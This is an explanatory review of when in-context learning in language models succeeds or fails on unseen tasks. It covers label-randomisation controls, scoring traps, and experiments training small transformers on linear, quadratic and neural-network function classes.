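# When In-Context Learning Fails on Unseen Tasks, and Why

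## What is in-context learning, and what counts as an unseen task?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given a few restaurant reviews labeled positive or negative and one without a label, the model can label the last one. This ability is most useful, and least certain, on tasks that did not appear in the model's training, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well it works there. They disagree partly because "unseen" can refer to several different situations.

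### How a prompt conveys a task

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The network's weights, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights during pretraining by running the model on a huge body of text and adjusting them to give the actual next token a higher probability. After pretraining, the user steers the model through the prompt, which serves as context for each new token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

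A prompt for the review task might look like this:

```
The soup arrived cold. → negative
We stayed for a second dessert. → positive
The waiter forgot us twice. → negative
Best noodles in town. →
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, or shot: a solved example, here an input with its correct output. The last line is the query. With k demonstrations, the model's prediction is the conditional probability

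$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$$

where each x is a review, each y a label, and θ stands for the weights. Adding or removing demonstrations alters what stands to the right of the bar. It leaves θ alone.

In-context learning changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each token on the way to a prediction. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed this directly in *ICLR*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk across it, and gave the list of visited words to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights model. As the walk grew longer, the activations for the words rearranged themselves into the shape of the grid, and soon afterwards the model became much better at naming a valid next step. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes such effects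 mathematically. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, running one block with the context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small change to some of its weights. This is a mathematical equivalence, and the stored weights don't actually change between prompts.

The term "in-context learning" dates from the first large demonstration of the ability, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as fit in its 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). A footnote leaves open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. Later papers define the term differently. *What Can Transformers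 Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) limits it to learning from input-output examples, while *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any case where earlier context improves later predictions, including matching a verb with its subject.

### Changing the weights instead

The older way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on examples of the task. The developer defines a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct outputs a low probability. This is usually the sum of −log p over the correct output tokens. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands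 of labelled examples per task. Test-time training uses the same procedure to make a brief, temporary update for a single test task.

Full fine-tuning of a large model produces a complete new set of weights for every task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by freezing each original weight matrix W₀ and training only an addition to it, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size used in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, whereas B and A at rank 2 have 49,152 in total. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, and that the adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried.

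### Senses of "unseen"

Distribution shift is a mismatch between training and test data. It can affect the inputs (P(X)), the rule that links outputs to inputs (P(Y | X)), or both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a change in the rule "concept shift". A function class is a family of input-output rules of one form, such as all linear functions, and it helps describe how far a rule has changed. These terms distinguish at least seven ways in which the review task can be new.

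| What is new at test time | Example with reviews |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Other restaurant reviews of the same kind |
| The distribution of the inputs | Reviews of surgical equipment in clipped technical prose |
| The names of the labels | "foo" for positive, "bar" for negative |
| The member of a known function class | Training covered "does it praise the food?" and "does it praise the service?"; the test asks about the parking |
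| The function class | The label depends on whether the number of words is odd |
| The combination of known steps | Judge the sentiment, then write the label in Finnish |
| The relation to prior knowledge | "negative" for praise, "positive" for complaints |

A single benchmark can include several kinds of unseen data. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes StrategyBench, which has one split that withholds only individual examples of trained tasks and others that withhold subtasks, whole tasks, or whole categories of task. A model could do well on the withheld examples and badly on the withheld categories, and "performance on unseen data" would accurately describe either score.

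Much of the research uses line fitting, because exact statements are easier to make about numbers than about reviews. A task is a weight vector w, the output is y = w·x, and the demonstrations are pairs of x and y. Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such prompts, with a fresh w for each, and tested them on vectors that were not in the training data, so each test task was a new member of a known function class. Memorizing the training vectors cannot explain the result, because the best of the 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2 on a test task, while the model's error was below 0.001 after 40 demonstrations.

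In that test, though, the new vectors came from the same distribution as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead train on vectors from one cap of a sphere and test on vectors from the rest of it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) measures the distance between the training and test distributions by the largest ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability. In a bound on the error after the shift, this ratio multiplies the ordinary error. If a test task is outside the pretraining support, the set of tasks with training probability above zero, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, but this doesn't mean the model will fail. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove that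 a simplified transformer can solve tasks of zero training probability if their vectors are sums of training directions.

Handling a new function class is harder, and two papers interpret the same theorem about it differently. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a transformer with one simplified attention layer, trained on linear tasks. Given long enough prompts, the model predicts about as well as the best linear rule for the demonstrations, even when the true rule is not linear. The paper concludes that the model readily tolerates "task shifts". *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the same result as evidence that the model can only apply the kind of function it was trained on. Both interpretations fit the mathematics. But if the true rule is y = x² and the inputs lie symmetrically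 around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, and a model that finds it predicts zero for every query, which few users would call learning the task.

A shift in the inputs can cause errors even when the rule is familiar. With one-dimensional inputs, the model in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* in effect averages the products of x and y over the demonstrations, divides by the variance of the training inputs, which is stored in its weights, and multiplies by the query. If the test inputs are spread twice as widely as the training inputs, their variance is four times as large, so every prediction is four times too big.

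A task with new label names may not be a new task, because a model can find the demonstration most like the query and copy its label, whatever the label is. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained small models on a linear rule with arbitrary output tokens. With enough variety in the training tokens, a model could handle tokens outside the training range, but that variety did not help when they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction between new instructions and new tasks in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. In Indian English "revert" can mean "reply", whereas in programming it mostly means "undo". A request to revert to a customer may therefore be an unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task.

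Tong and colleagues also consider tasks that never appeared in training but can be broken into steps that did. Their analysis assumes the breakdown is known and doesn't address how to find it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding it can be hard. In one of the paper's tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so "\* Eager Proud #" becomes "Humble Listless". The prompt gave examples of each operation alone and a few of both together. Adding more examples of the single operations made the models worse at the combination, often because they carried out only one operation.

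Park and colleagues also tested a rule that contradicts prior knowledge by repeating their experiment with the days of the week in a scrambled circle. The normal order of the week remained the dominant pattern in the activations, and the scrambled order appeared as a weaker one. But with enough context, the model's answers followed the scrambled order.

Many apparent conflicts in the literature come from these differences in what counts as unseen. Wang, Wang and colleagues contrast studies that report success on new weight vectors or abstract labels with others that report failure when the inputs or the rule shift, and both groups can be right. Commercial language models are harder to judge because outsiders seldom know what their training data contained. Brown and colleagues claimed only that some of their tests were "unlikely to be directly contained in the training set".

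### Recognising a task and learning one

A correct answer on a new-looking task can come about in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use the term task recognition when the prompt serves to pick out a task the model can already do, and task learning when the model acquires from the prompt an input-output rule it did not have. They make the first idea precise. Under pure task recognition,

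$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so the prediction depends on which inputs and which labels occur and ignores how they pair up. In the restaurant prompt above, one could shuffle the labels among the three reviews and still get "positive" for the noodles. The reviews and the two label words are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model's prior, meaning what it expects before any demonstrations, does the rest. Under task learning the pairing matters, and shuffled labels should ruin the answer. An influential theory treats all in-context learning as a kind of recognition, in which the demonstrations are evidence about which known task is at hand.

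Task recognition and task learning are hard to separate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching it to a more abstract pattern from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Still, the two seem to behave differently. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

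### Failure compared with what?

In-context learning has to be judged a failure by comparison with a stated standard that it falls short of. A low score alone is not enough, because the examples may not contain enough information to solve the task. For instance, fewer than 20 noiseless demonstrations do not determine a linear rule in 20 dimensions, so no method can recover it reliably.

The weakest baseline for in-context learning is chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, to sort words into ten classes defined by a random linear rule, and its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. A second baseline is the same model without demonstrations, which shows how much they contribute. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations and 85.0 with several, so the demonstrations added only 3.5 points. Fine-tuned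 models are a stronger baseline, and the best systems at the time scored above 90 on CoQA.

Studies of synthetic tasks usually compare the model with a reference learner, a known method that gets the same examples. For line fitting, the reference is often least squares, which picks the line with the smallest squared error. With 20 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, least squares makes no error, while the transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 with 40 demonstrations.

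Whether a model appears to succeed on unseen tasks can depend on the baseline. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on tasks from a small cap of a sphere. With few demonstrations, these models beat least squares on new tasks from that cap because their prior was already close to the answer. They did badly on tasks from the far side of the sphere. On those far-side tasks, some models trained on somewhat wider caps were still much worse than least squares but beat the Bayes-optimal predictor for their own training distribution, because that predictor gives no weight to tasks outside the cap.

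## How can a test separate learning from prior knowledge?

A model that classifies 88% of restaurant reviews correctly after reading sixteen demonstrations may have learned nothing from them. It may already have been able to classify reviews, and the demonstrations only showed which task the user wanted. The test reviews and their labels may also have been in its pretraining data. Researchers therefore repeat the test, removing one possible source of correct answers each time, and measure how far the score falls.

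### Removing the demonstrations

The simplest control is to run the same test without demonstrations. The difference in scores shows how much the demonstrations help but not why, and it depends on how clearly the bare prompt states the task. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four models on nine classification datasets with five demonstrations. They checked whether each answer named a permitted label, and whether the scoring program recognised the wording. Much of the gain came from answers that had failed one of these checks without demonstrations. Among answers that passed both checks with and without demonstrations, the demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but made a comparable number of right ones wrong. A detailed instruction that listed the labels worked about as well as the demonstrations, so a fair baseline should at least list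 the labels.

This control is also weak against data contamination, which means test items in the training data. A model that has memorised a benchmark should do well even without demonstrations, but demonstrations in the benchmark's own format might help it reproduce memorised answers, which would look like learning. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, and indirect evidence is hard to interpret. *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on physics and computer science questions that were already published, paraphrased, or newly written. Six graders gave the highest marks on the published questions. GPT-4 had probably seen these in training, as the paper suggests, but published questions may also be more standard and therefore easier.

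A safer test uses material that cannot have been in the training data. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) asked models to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. Llama 2 models beat chance. Since the messages had never been public, the models must have learned from the prompt which style belonged to which writer, although pretraining had presumably taught them to recognize differences in style generally.

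### Randomising the labels

A better-known control keeps the demonstrations but assigns their labels at random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) applied it to six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. They used each model in two ways, predicting the label from the input or the input from the label, and counted these as twelve models. Demonstrations with correct labels generally produced better scores than no demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

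Other changes hurt performance more. Swapping the demonstration inputs for unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from inputs. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels exist, and how inputs and labels are laid out. They wrote that if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". However, all 26 datasets came from established benchmarks, and the researchers warn that in-context learning may not work when the model has not already learned that link in pretraining.

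An example with invented numbers shows how to read this control. Suppose a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly without demonstrations, 85% with randomly labelled ones, and 88% with correct ones. The demonstrations add 8 points in all. Random labels already deliver 5 of these, so only 3 depend on the labels being correct. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) defines a ratio for this comparison:

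$$\frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}} = \frac{88 - 85}{88 - 80} = \frac{3}{8}$$

where A is accuracy. Even the 3 points need care. Random labels can mislead a model that does use the pairing, so the gap may combine the benefit of correct labels with the harm from wrong ones. The ratio also becomes unstable when the demonstrations add little, because the denominator is then close to zero.

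Later work considerably revised the result of Min and colleagues. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that the averages hid large differences between datasets. Over 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percent of wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J did as much as 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The datasets where labels seemed not to matter were mostly ones where the models did poorly even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower accuracy much.

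Kossen and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to the labels. In a two-label task, a model's confidence in the correct label can drop from 95% to 60% without changing its accuracy. The log likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, falls when this happens. By this measure, random labels almost always hurt if the model did better than guessing with correct labels. They hurt the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, on all nine tasks. The damage grew with the number of demonstrations and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations and had tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights. Their finding therefore holds for accuracy on familiar tasks with few demonstrations, but it is poor evidence that models ignore labels.

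### Making the labels meaningless

A third control replaces "positive" and "negative" with symbols such as 0 and 1, so that the label names no longer reveal the task. Pan and colleagues used this control alongside random labels to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. The first used correct labels. The second used random labels, which should leave only task recognition. The third removed the task instructions, used abstract symbols as labels, and reassigned the symbols to the classes for every prompt, because even symbols carry associations, such as "0" with negative.

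With random labels, accuracy was roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations, but still above guessing, by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did badly and gained little from more demonstrations, while large models improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones. With 32, the largest models scored well above their accuracy with random labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models of every size thus showed task recognition, but it was mainly the large ones that showed task learning.

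Pan and colleagues found no significant gap between small models' performance with correct labels and with random ones, but Kossen and colleagues found a gap in log likelihood even at 7 billion parameters. They add that a capable model might detect that the labels are random and produce random answers to match. Its score with random labels would then understate how well it recognises the task.

Meaningless labels prevent a model from inferring the task from the label names, but the model may still rely on prior knowledge to tell the classes apart. For example, it may already distinguish praise from complaint and use the prompt only to link praise to the label 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao, 2026) describes a mechanism of this kind in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. At each arbitrary label, the network stores the class of the preceding demonstration, which it can later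 match with the query. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023), large models lost little accuracy with labels such as "foo" and "bar", but they could have either learned the classes from the prompt or already known them.

### Making the rule itself new

A researcher can also exclude prior knowledge of the distinction by generating the rule at random, for example by drawing a random linear function or inventing an artificial language. Training text can then contain the specific rule only by coincidence. Success shows that the model took the details from the prompt, although it may already have known the function class. Failure is ambiguous because the model may have struggled with the unusual input, such as strings of arbitrary symbols, rather than with learning the rule.

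de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used artificial alphabets in nine tasks, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros. The strings were new to the models, but that particular rule is in every computer science textbook. A further control dealt with the instructions by replacing their wording with random words. As demonstrations were added, these nonsense prompts came close to the real ones or matched them, so the demonstrations must have been doing most of the work.

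When the prompt states a rule or describes a procedure, the matching control removes that material and keeps the request. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 long contexts, including the laws of fictional countries and the manuals of invented products, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This rules out ready-made answers from pretraining, but not partial knowledge, because an answer counted only if it met every criterion. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers and robots, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time without the rule.

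An agent can also pass a test with one rule per situation because its habits happen to agree with the rule. ICLWorld has three conflicting rules for each task, with the same goal and starting point, so an agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one. On 37 computer tasks with rules shown by video, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 75.7% under one set of rules, 48.6% under each of the other two, and 37.8% under all three. The drop from 75.7% to 37.8% overstates the role of habit, because the score for all three could not have been higher than 48.6%.

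### Measuring what remains

Three measures quantify the results of these controls. The first is accuracy as a function of the number of demonstrations, A(k). A(0) reflects prior knowledge and the wording of the prompt, and the rest of the curve shows whether more demonstrations help. De Wynter varied k from 0 to 100 and found the highest average accuracy at 50 to 100 demonstrations, so a test that stops at five can miss most of the improvement. Because demonstrations also teach the format, a rising curve should be compared with the curve for random labels.

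The second is the excess error over a reference learner that gets the same k examples:

$$E(k) = \text{error}_{\text{model}}(k) - \text{error}_{\text{reference}}(k)$$

If a model does much worse than a simple learner given the same examples, the examples contained usable information that the model failed to extract. For example, in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a simple logistic regression learned something from examples with altered inputs, while LLaMA-2-70B stayed near or below chance.

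A small excess over the reference is less informative. The model may have used prior knowledge to beat the reference, or the reference may have done nearly as well because the task requires little learning. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, selected demonstrations similar to each query and compared the language model with a program that chose the most common label among them. On the two tasks where the demonstrations helped substantially, this program recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement.

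The third measure is the change in accuracy as the test data become less like the demonstrations. de Wynter defines the distance as δ = ‖P − Q‖∞, the largest difference between the probabilities that the demonstration distribution P and the test distribution Q give to the same input. If a model has found the rule, its accuracy should hardly depend on δ. If it relies on regularities that happen to hold among the demonstrations, its accuracy should fall as δ grows. Accuracy fell in de Wynter's tests, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or used automatically optimised instructions. Accuracy can also fall because distant inputs are harder in themselves. Testing a reference learner on the same data helps to separate the two effects.

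### Two scoring traps

A scoring program may count a badly formatted answer as a failure to learn. Long and colleagues give the example of a program that accepts "non-entailment" and "not entail" but rejects "no-entailment". Correct formatting need not depend on the rule. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels in prompts for two audio-language models did not affect how often their answers had the right format. One remedy, which Min and colleagues used, is to compare the model's probabilities for the permitted labels and ignore its free text. Another is to mark unreadable answers separately and leave them out of the score, as in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). But if the unreadable answers come mostly from hard queries, leaving them out makes the score too high. A format error is also sometimes a real failure, because the format is the rule, as when a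 user asks for every file name in a particular style.

All-or-nothing scoring can make partial learning look like none. Tasks in CL-bench have 16.6 criteria on average, and the best model tested, GPT-5.1, met all of them on 23.7% of tasks. In an invented example, a model that meets each of 17 independent criteria 92% of the time would pass about 24% of tasks (0.92¹⁷). At 96% per criterion, it would pass 50%. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows that a model can learn most of the material and still have a low pass rate. ICLWorld therefore adds a partial score for the steps that a failed run completes correctly.

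Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate because a procedure that omits one safety step may be worthless. In one CL-bench task, a user asked for a drone delivery using a nonexistent command meant to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request. The response scored zero, even though it met two of the four criteria.

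## Can a model learn a kind of function it was never trained on?

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial language model was trained on, so some researchers train small transformers from scratch on functions they generate themselves. This lets them test a model on a class of functions that they know was absent from its training. In most of these experiments, the model fits the new examples with a function from a class it was trained on, even when functions of that class fit poorly.

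### Training a transformer on functions

Garg and colleagues introduced the usual set-up in 2022, and papers such as *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) still use a version of it. Their model had the architecture of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but only 9.5 million weights, and its training data contained no text. For each training prompt, a program chose a random function f, drew random inputs of 20 numbers each, and computed the outputs. The model received the sequence x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

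Garg and colleagues also trained separate models on function classes harder than linear rules. One class was decision trees that check the signs of four inputs in turn and then return an output. After 100 demonstrations of a new tree, the transformer had an error of 0.12, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. XGBoost, a standard program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 if it received only the signs of the inputs. A transformer trained on a complicated class of functions can therefore acquire a good procedure for learning new functions from that class.

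One of their tests did change the function class. They trained a model on small neural networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \alpha_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x)$$

and tested it on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 demonstrations and 0.01 after 100. An ordinary neural network fitted to the same demonstrations by gradient descent had errors of 0.37 and 0.003, while least squares made no error from 20 demonstrations on. The transformer thus learned linear functions, but about as slowly as a neural network does. Linear functions are also a mild test of novelty here, because w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x). Two of the hundred terms can produce any linear function, although random sampling would almost never do so.

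### Testing on a different function class

Wang and colleagues ran a more systematic version of this test. They trained each GPT-2 model from scratch on one of three classes, again with 20 inputs: linear functions, quadratic functions, and small neural networks like those above. The quadratic functions had the form y = w·x², which squares each input before weighting it. They tested every model on all three classes. For comparison, they also used gradient descent to fit an ordinary linear, quadratic or neural-network model to the demonstrations in the test prompts.

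Each transformer reached an error near zero on new functions from its own class. On another class, given enough demonstrations, its error approached that of the ordinary model from its training class. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as badly on quadratic ones as a linear fit, which does very badly here because the best linear fit is flat, as it was for y = x². Training on more linear functions, up to a million, did not help.

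Similar average errors are fairly weak evidence that two methods do the same thing, since the methods could be wrong on different queries. The shape of the error curve is more specific evidence. When the models trained on linear or quadratic functions were tested on a new class of functions, their error rose to a peak at 20 demonstrations and then fell.

Least squares has such a peak when the number of demonstrations equals the number of weights. With fewer demonstrations, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the method picks the smallest. With more, it cannot fit every point, so it averages out the deviations. With 20 demonstrations and 20 weights, usually only one weight vector fits every point. That vector must also fit any nonlinear part of the outputs, which can make its weights huge. For example, with two weights, suppose the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) have outputs 0 and 0.5. The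 only exact fit has weights −5 and 5, so it predicts −10 for a query at (1, −1).

If the true function is linear and the outputs have no noise, the exact fit is correct, so there is no peak. Garg and colleagues had seen the peak in their linear model after adding noise to the outputs. Wang and colleagues added no noise, but the quadratic part of their outputs had the same effect on a linear fit. The quadratic model also peaks at 20 because it too has 20 weights to find, one for each squared input. Neural networks can show similar peaks, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the peak unique to linear regression. But a peak at exactly 20 is hard to explain unless the transformer is doing something close to solving for 20 weights.

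### New labels for a familiar rule

These results seem to conflict with language models' success with labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues attribute that success to retrieval, in which the model copies the label from a similar demonstration. They first tested whether a small transformer could learn to do this. Each input was one of five vectors from a numbered table, and its label was the vector s rows further down. The shift s was the same throughout a prompt but varied between prompts. The model could solve the task by finding an earlier copy of the query and repeating the vector that followed it.

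They trained three models, with shifts of 50 to 150, 50 to 250, and 50 to 450. All three did well on shifts of 50 to 150. On shifts of 500 to 600, which produced labels absent from all three models' training, the models trained on wider ranges had lower error. The model with the widest range also had more induction heads, the parts of a transformer that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

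A second task added a rule that the model had to infer. The program computed w·x, multiplied it by 0.4, rounded down, and added a shift, s, to get the row number of the label. If w·x is 6.2 and s is 150, the label is row 152. Estimating w is like judging whether a review is positive, and s determines the arbitrary name of the answer. With about 50 demonstrations, the correct label had very probably appeared in the prompt. Again, models trained on a wider range of shifts did better on new labels. In a preprint of the study by Wang and colleagues, only the model trained on the widest range, 100 to 2,000, did well on them.

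The wider range did not help with a quadratic rule at test time, although the correct labels still appeared among the demonstrations. To copy the right label, a model must identify which demonstrations belong with the query, and a model trained on linear functions groups them by the wrong rule. The experiment shows that a model can succeed with new labels by applying a familiar rule and copying labels from the demonstrations. A good score with "foo" and "bar" is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a new kind of rule, though the experiment doesn't show that large language models always succeed in this way.

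The test in which Llama-2-7B failed to sort words into ten classes comes from the same study. The random linear rule applied to each token's embedding, the long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and each class had an arbitrary token as its label. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, both stayed near chance even with up to 1,000 demonstrations. Both did much better on a retrieval version, in which the prompt repeated the same ten token–label pairs, and Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose quickly after the first ten pairs.

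This is weaker evidence than the experiments on small transformers, because the low scores may partly reflect how hard the rule was to detect. In the Llama-3 version, the rule used only the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each embedding, so the prompt would look to a reader like random words with random labels. At most 1,000 examples were available. That would be plenty for ordinary regression on the right 30 numbers, but extracting the rule from all 4,096 would be much harder. Wang and colleagues did show that a small GPT-2 could solve a similar task after training on it, but its embeddings had only 20 numbers.

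In another of their tests, which used ordinary words, Llama-3-8B received demonstrations in which the answer was spelled backwards. If the task was to give the antonym in reverse, for example, the correct output for "hot" would be "dloc". The model produced the reversed query ("toh") more often than the reversed answer, and the same happened with capital cities and with translations into French and German. Accuracy was low for both kinds of output. Wang and colleagues suggest that reversing a word is more common in training text than answering a question and then reversing the answer.

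### Choosing among trained functions

A language model's training data contain many kinds of task, so Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on a mixture of all three function classes. They tested it on four others: square roots, cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with a different type of unit. In each case, its error was close to that of the best single-class model. The mixed model had apparently used the trained class that best fitted the demonstrations. They call this a "low-test-error preference", where "test error" means the error on the demonstrations in the test prompt.

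They support this with a theorem about a simpler case, in which the training data consist of several groups of noisy linear tasks. Each group has its own typical inputs and its own typical weight vector. The best possible predictor for such data answers with a weighted combination of the groups. For two groups α and β, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\, e^{\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w}$$

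where π is a group's share of the training data and π̃ is its weight after the demonstrations. The term Ψ_μ favours the group whose typical inputs are closer to those in the prompt. The paper proves that, under some conditions, Ψ_w is zero or positive if the typical rule of α has a lower error on the demonstrations than that of β. If the groups were equally common, their inputs equally close, and Ψ_w equal to 3, α would get about 20 times the weight of β.

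The formula is a form of Bayesian updating, and it applies to any architecture that reaches the lowest possible training loss. The weighted combination is always a linear rule, so the predictor cannot produce a quadratic one, no matter how many quadratic examples it gets. The two terms can also conflict, for instance when the inputs resemble one group and the rule resembles another.

The preference for the best-fitting rule also appeared in a pretrained language model. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that could be classified by sentiment, by subject or by location, and used meaningless strings such as "RqF" as labels. As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's answers increasingly followed the criterion used to assign the labels. The model had presumably encountered all three criteria in training.

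If training has covered only one rule, there is nothing to choose from. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, prove a result of this kind for repeated patterns. Their training sequences consist of blocks in which the third token repeats the first:

```
a b a   c d c   e f e
```

Each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and the tokens change from sequence to sequence. At test time, the third token of each block repeats the second instead, and the last block is incomplete:

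```
a b b   c d d   e f
```

The next token should be f, but according to the theorem, a model with the lowest possible training loss will output e, however many blocks come before. Copying the first token of the block was always correct in training, so the model never needed to use the pattern in the earlier blocks. In experiments, one-layer and five-layer transformers had accuracy between 0% and 1%.

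Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the training data matters. Its training sequences contained two patterns, one repeating the first token of a block and one repeating the second. The best five-layer model continued new sequences of either kind with 97 to 98% accuracy. It had learned to use earlier blocks to decide which token to copy, which models trained on a single pattern did not need to do.

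A model that can choose between two function classes may still be unable to combine them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves. It predicted well when the demonstrations came from either class. When they came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted well only if one of the two dominated. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not follow the demonstrations.

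This result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a model prefers the function with the lowest error. A model that chose the better of the two classes and fitted it well should produce a reasonable line or wave, but the model of Yadlowsky and colleagues sometimes produced neither. Picking the best function from its training describes the average errors that Wang and colleagues measured well, but a model may not do this for every function far from the training data.

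### Failures within a familiar function class

A model can also fail on a function class it was trained for if the inputs or the particular function are unusual. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs, each centered on zero. They then moved the center of every input to 2 or to 4 without changing the rule for producing outputs. At 2, the transformers got worse gradually, while a simpler type of network became erratic. At 4, neither could learn from the demonstrations any more. The average input was then about 12.6 units from the origin, compared with about 3.2 for a typical training input. On noiseless data, least squares would have recovered the function at any distance.

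Garg and colleagues had found a similar weakness. After 40 demonstrations, tripling the size of the inputs raised their linear model's error from 0.0006 to 0.58, but tripling the weights of the function raised it only to 0.028. Their transformer was fairly robust to several other changes, such as demonstrations that all came from one region of the input space, but it had evidently learned an approximation that works over a limited range.

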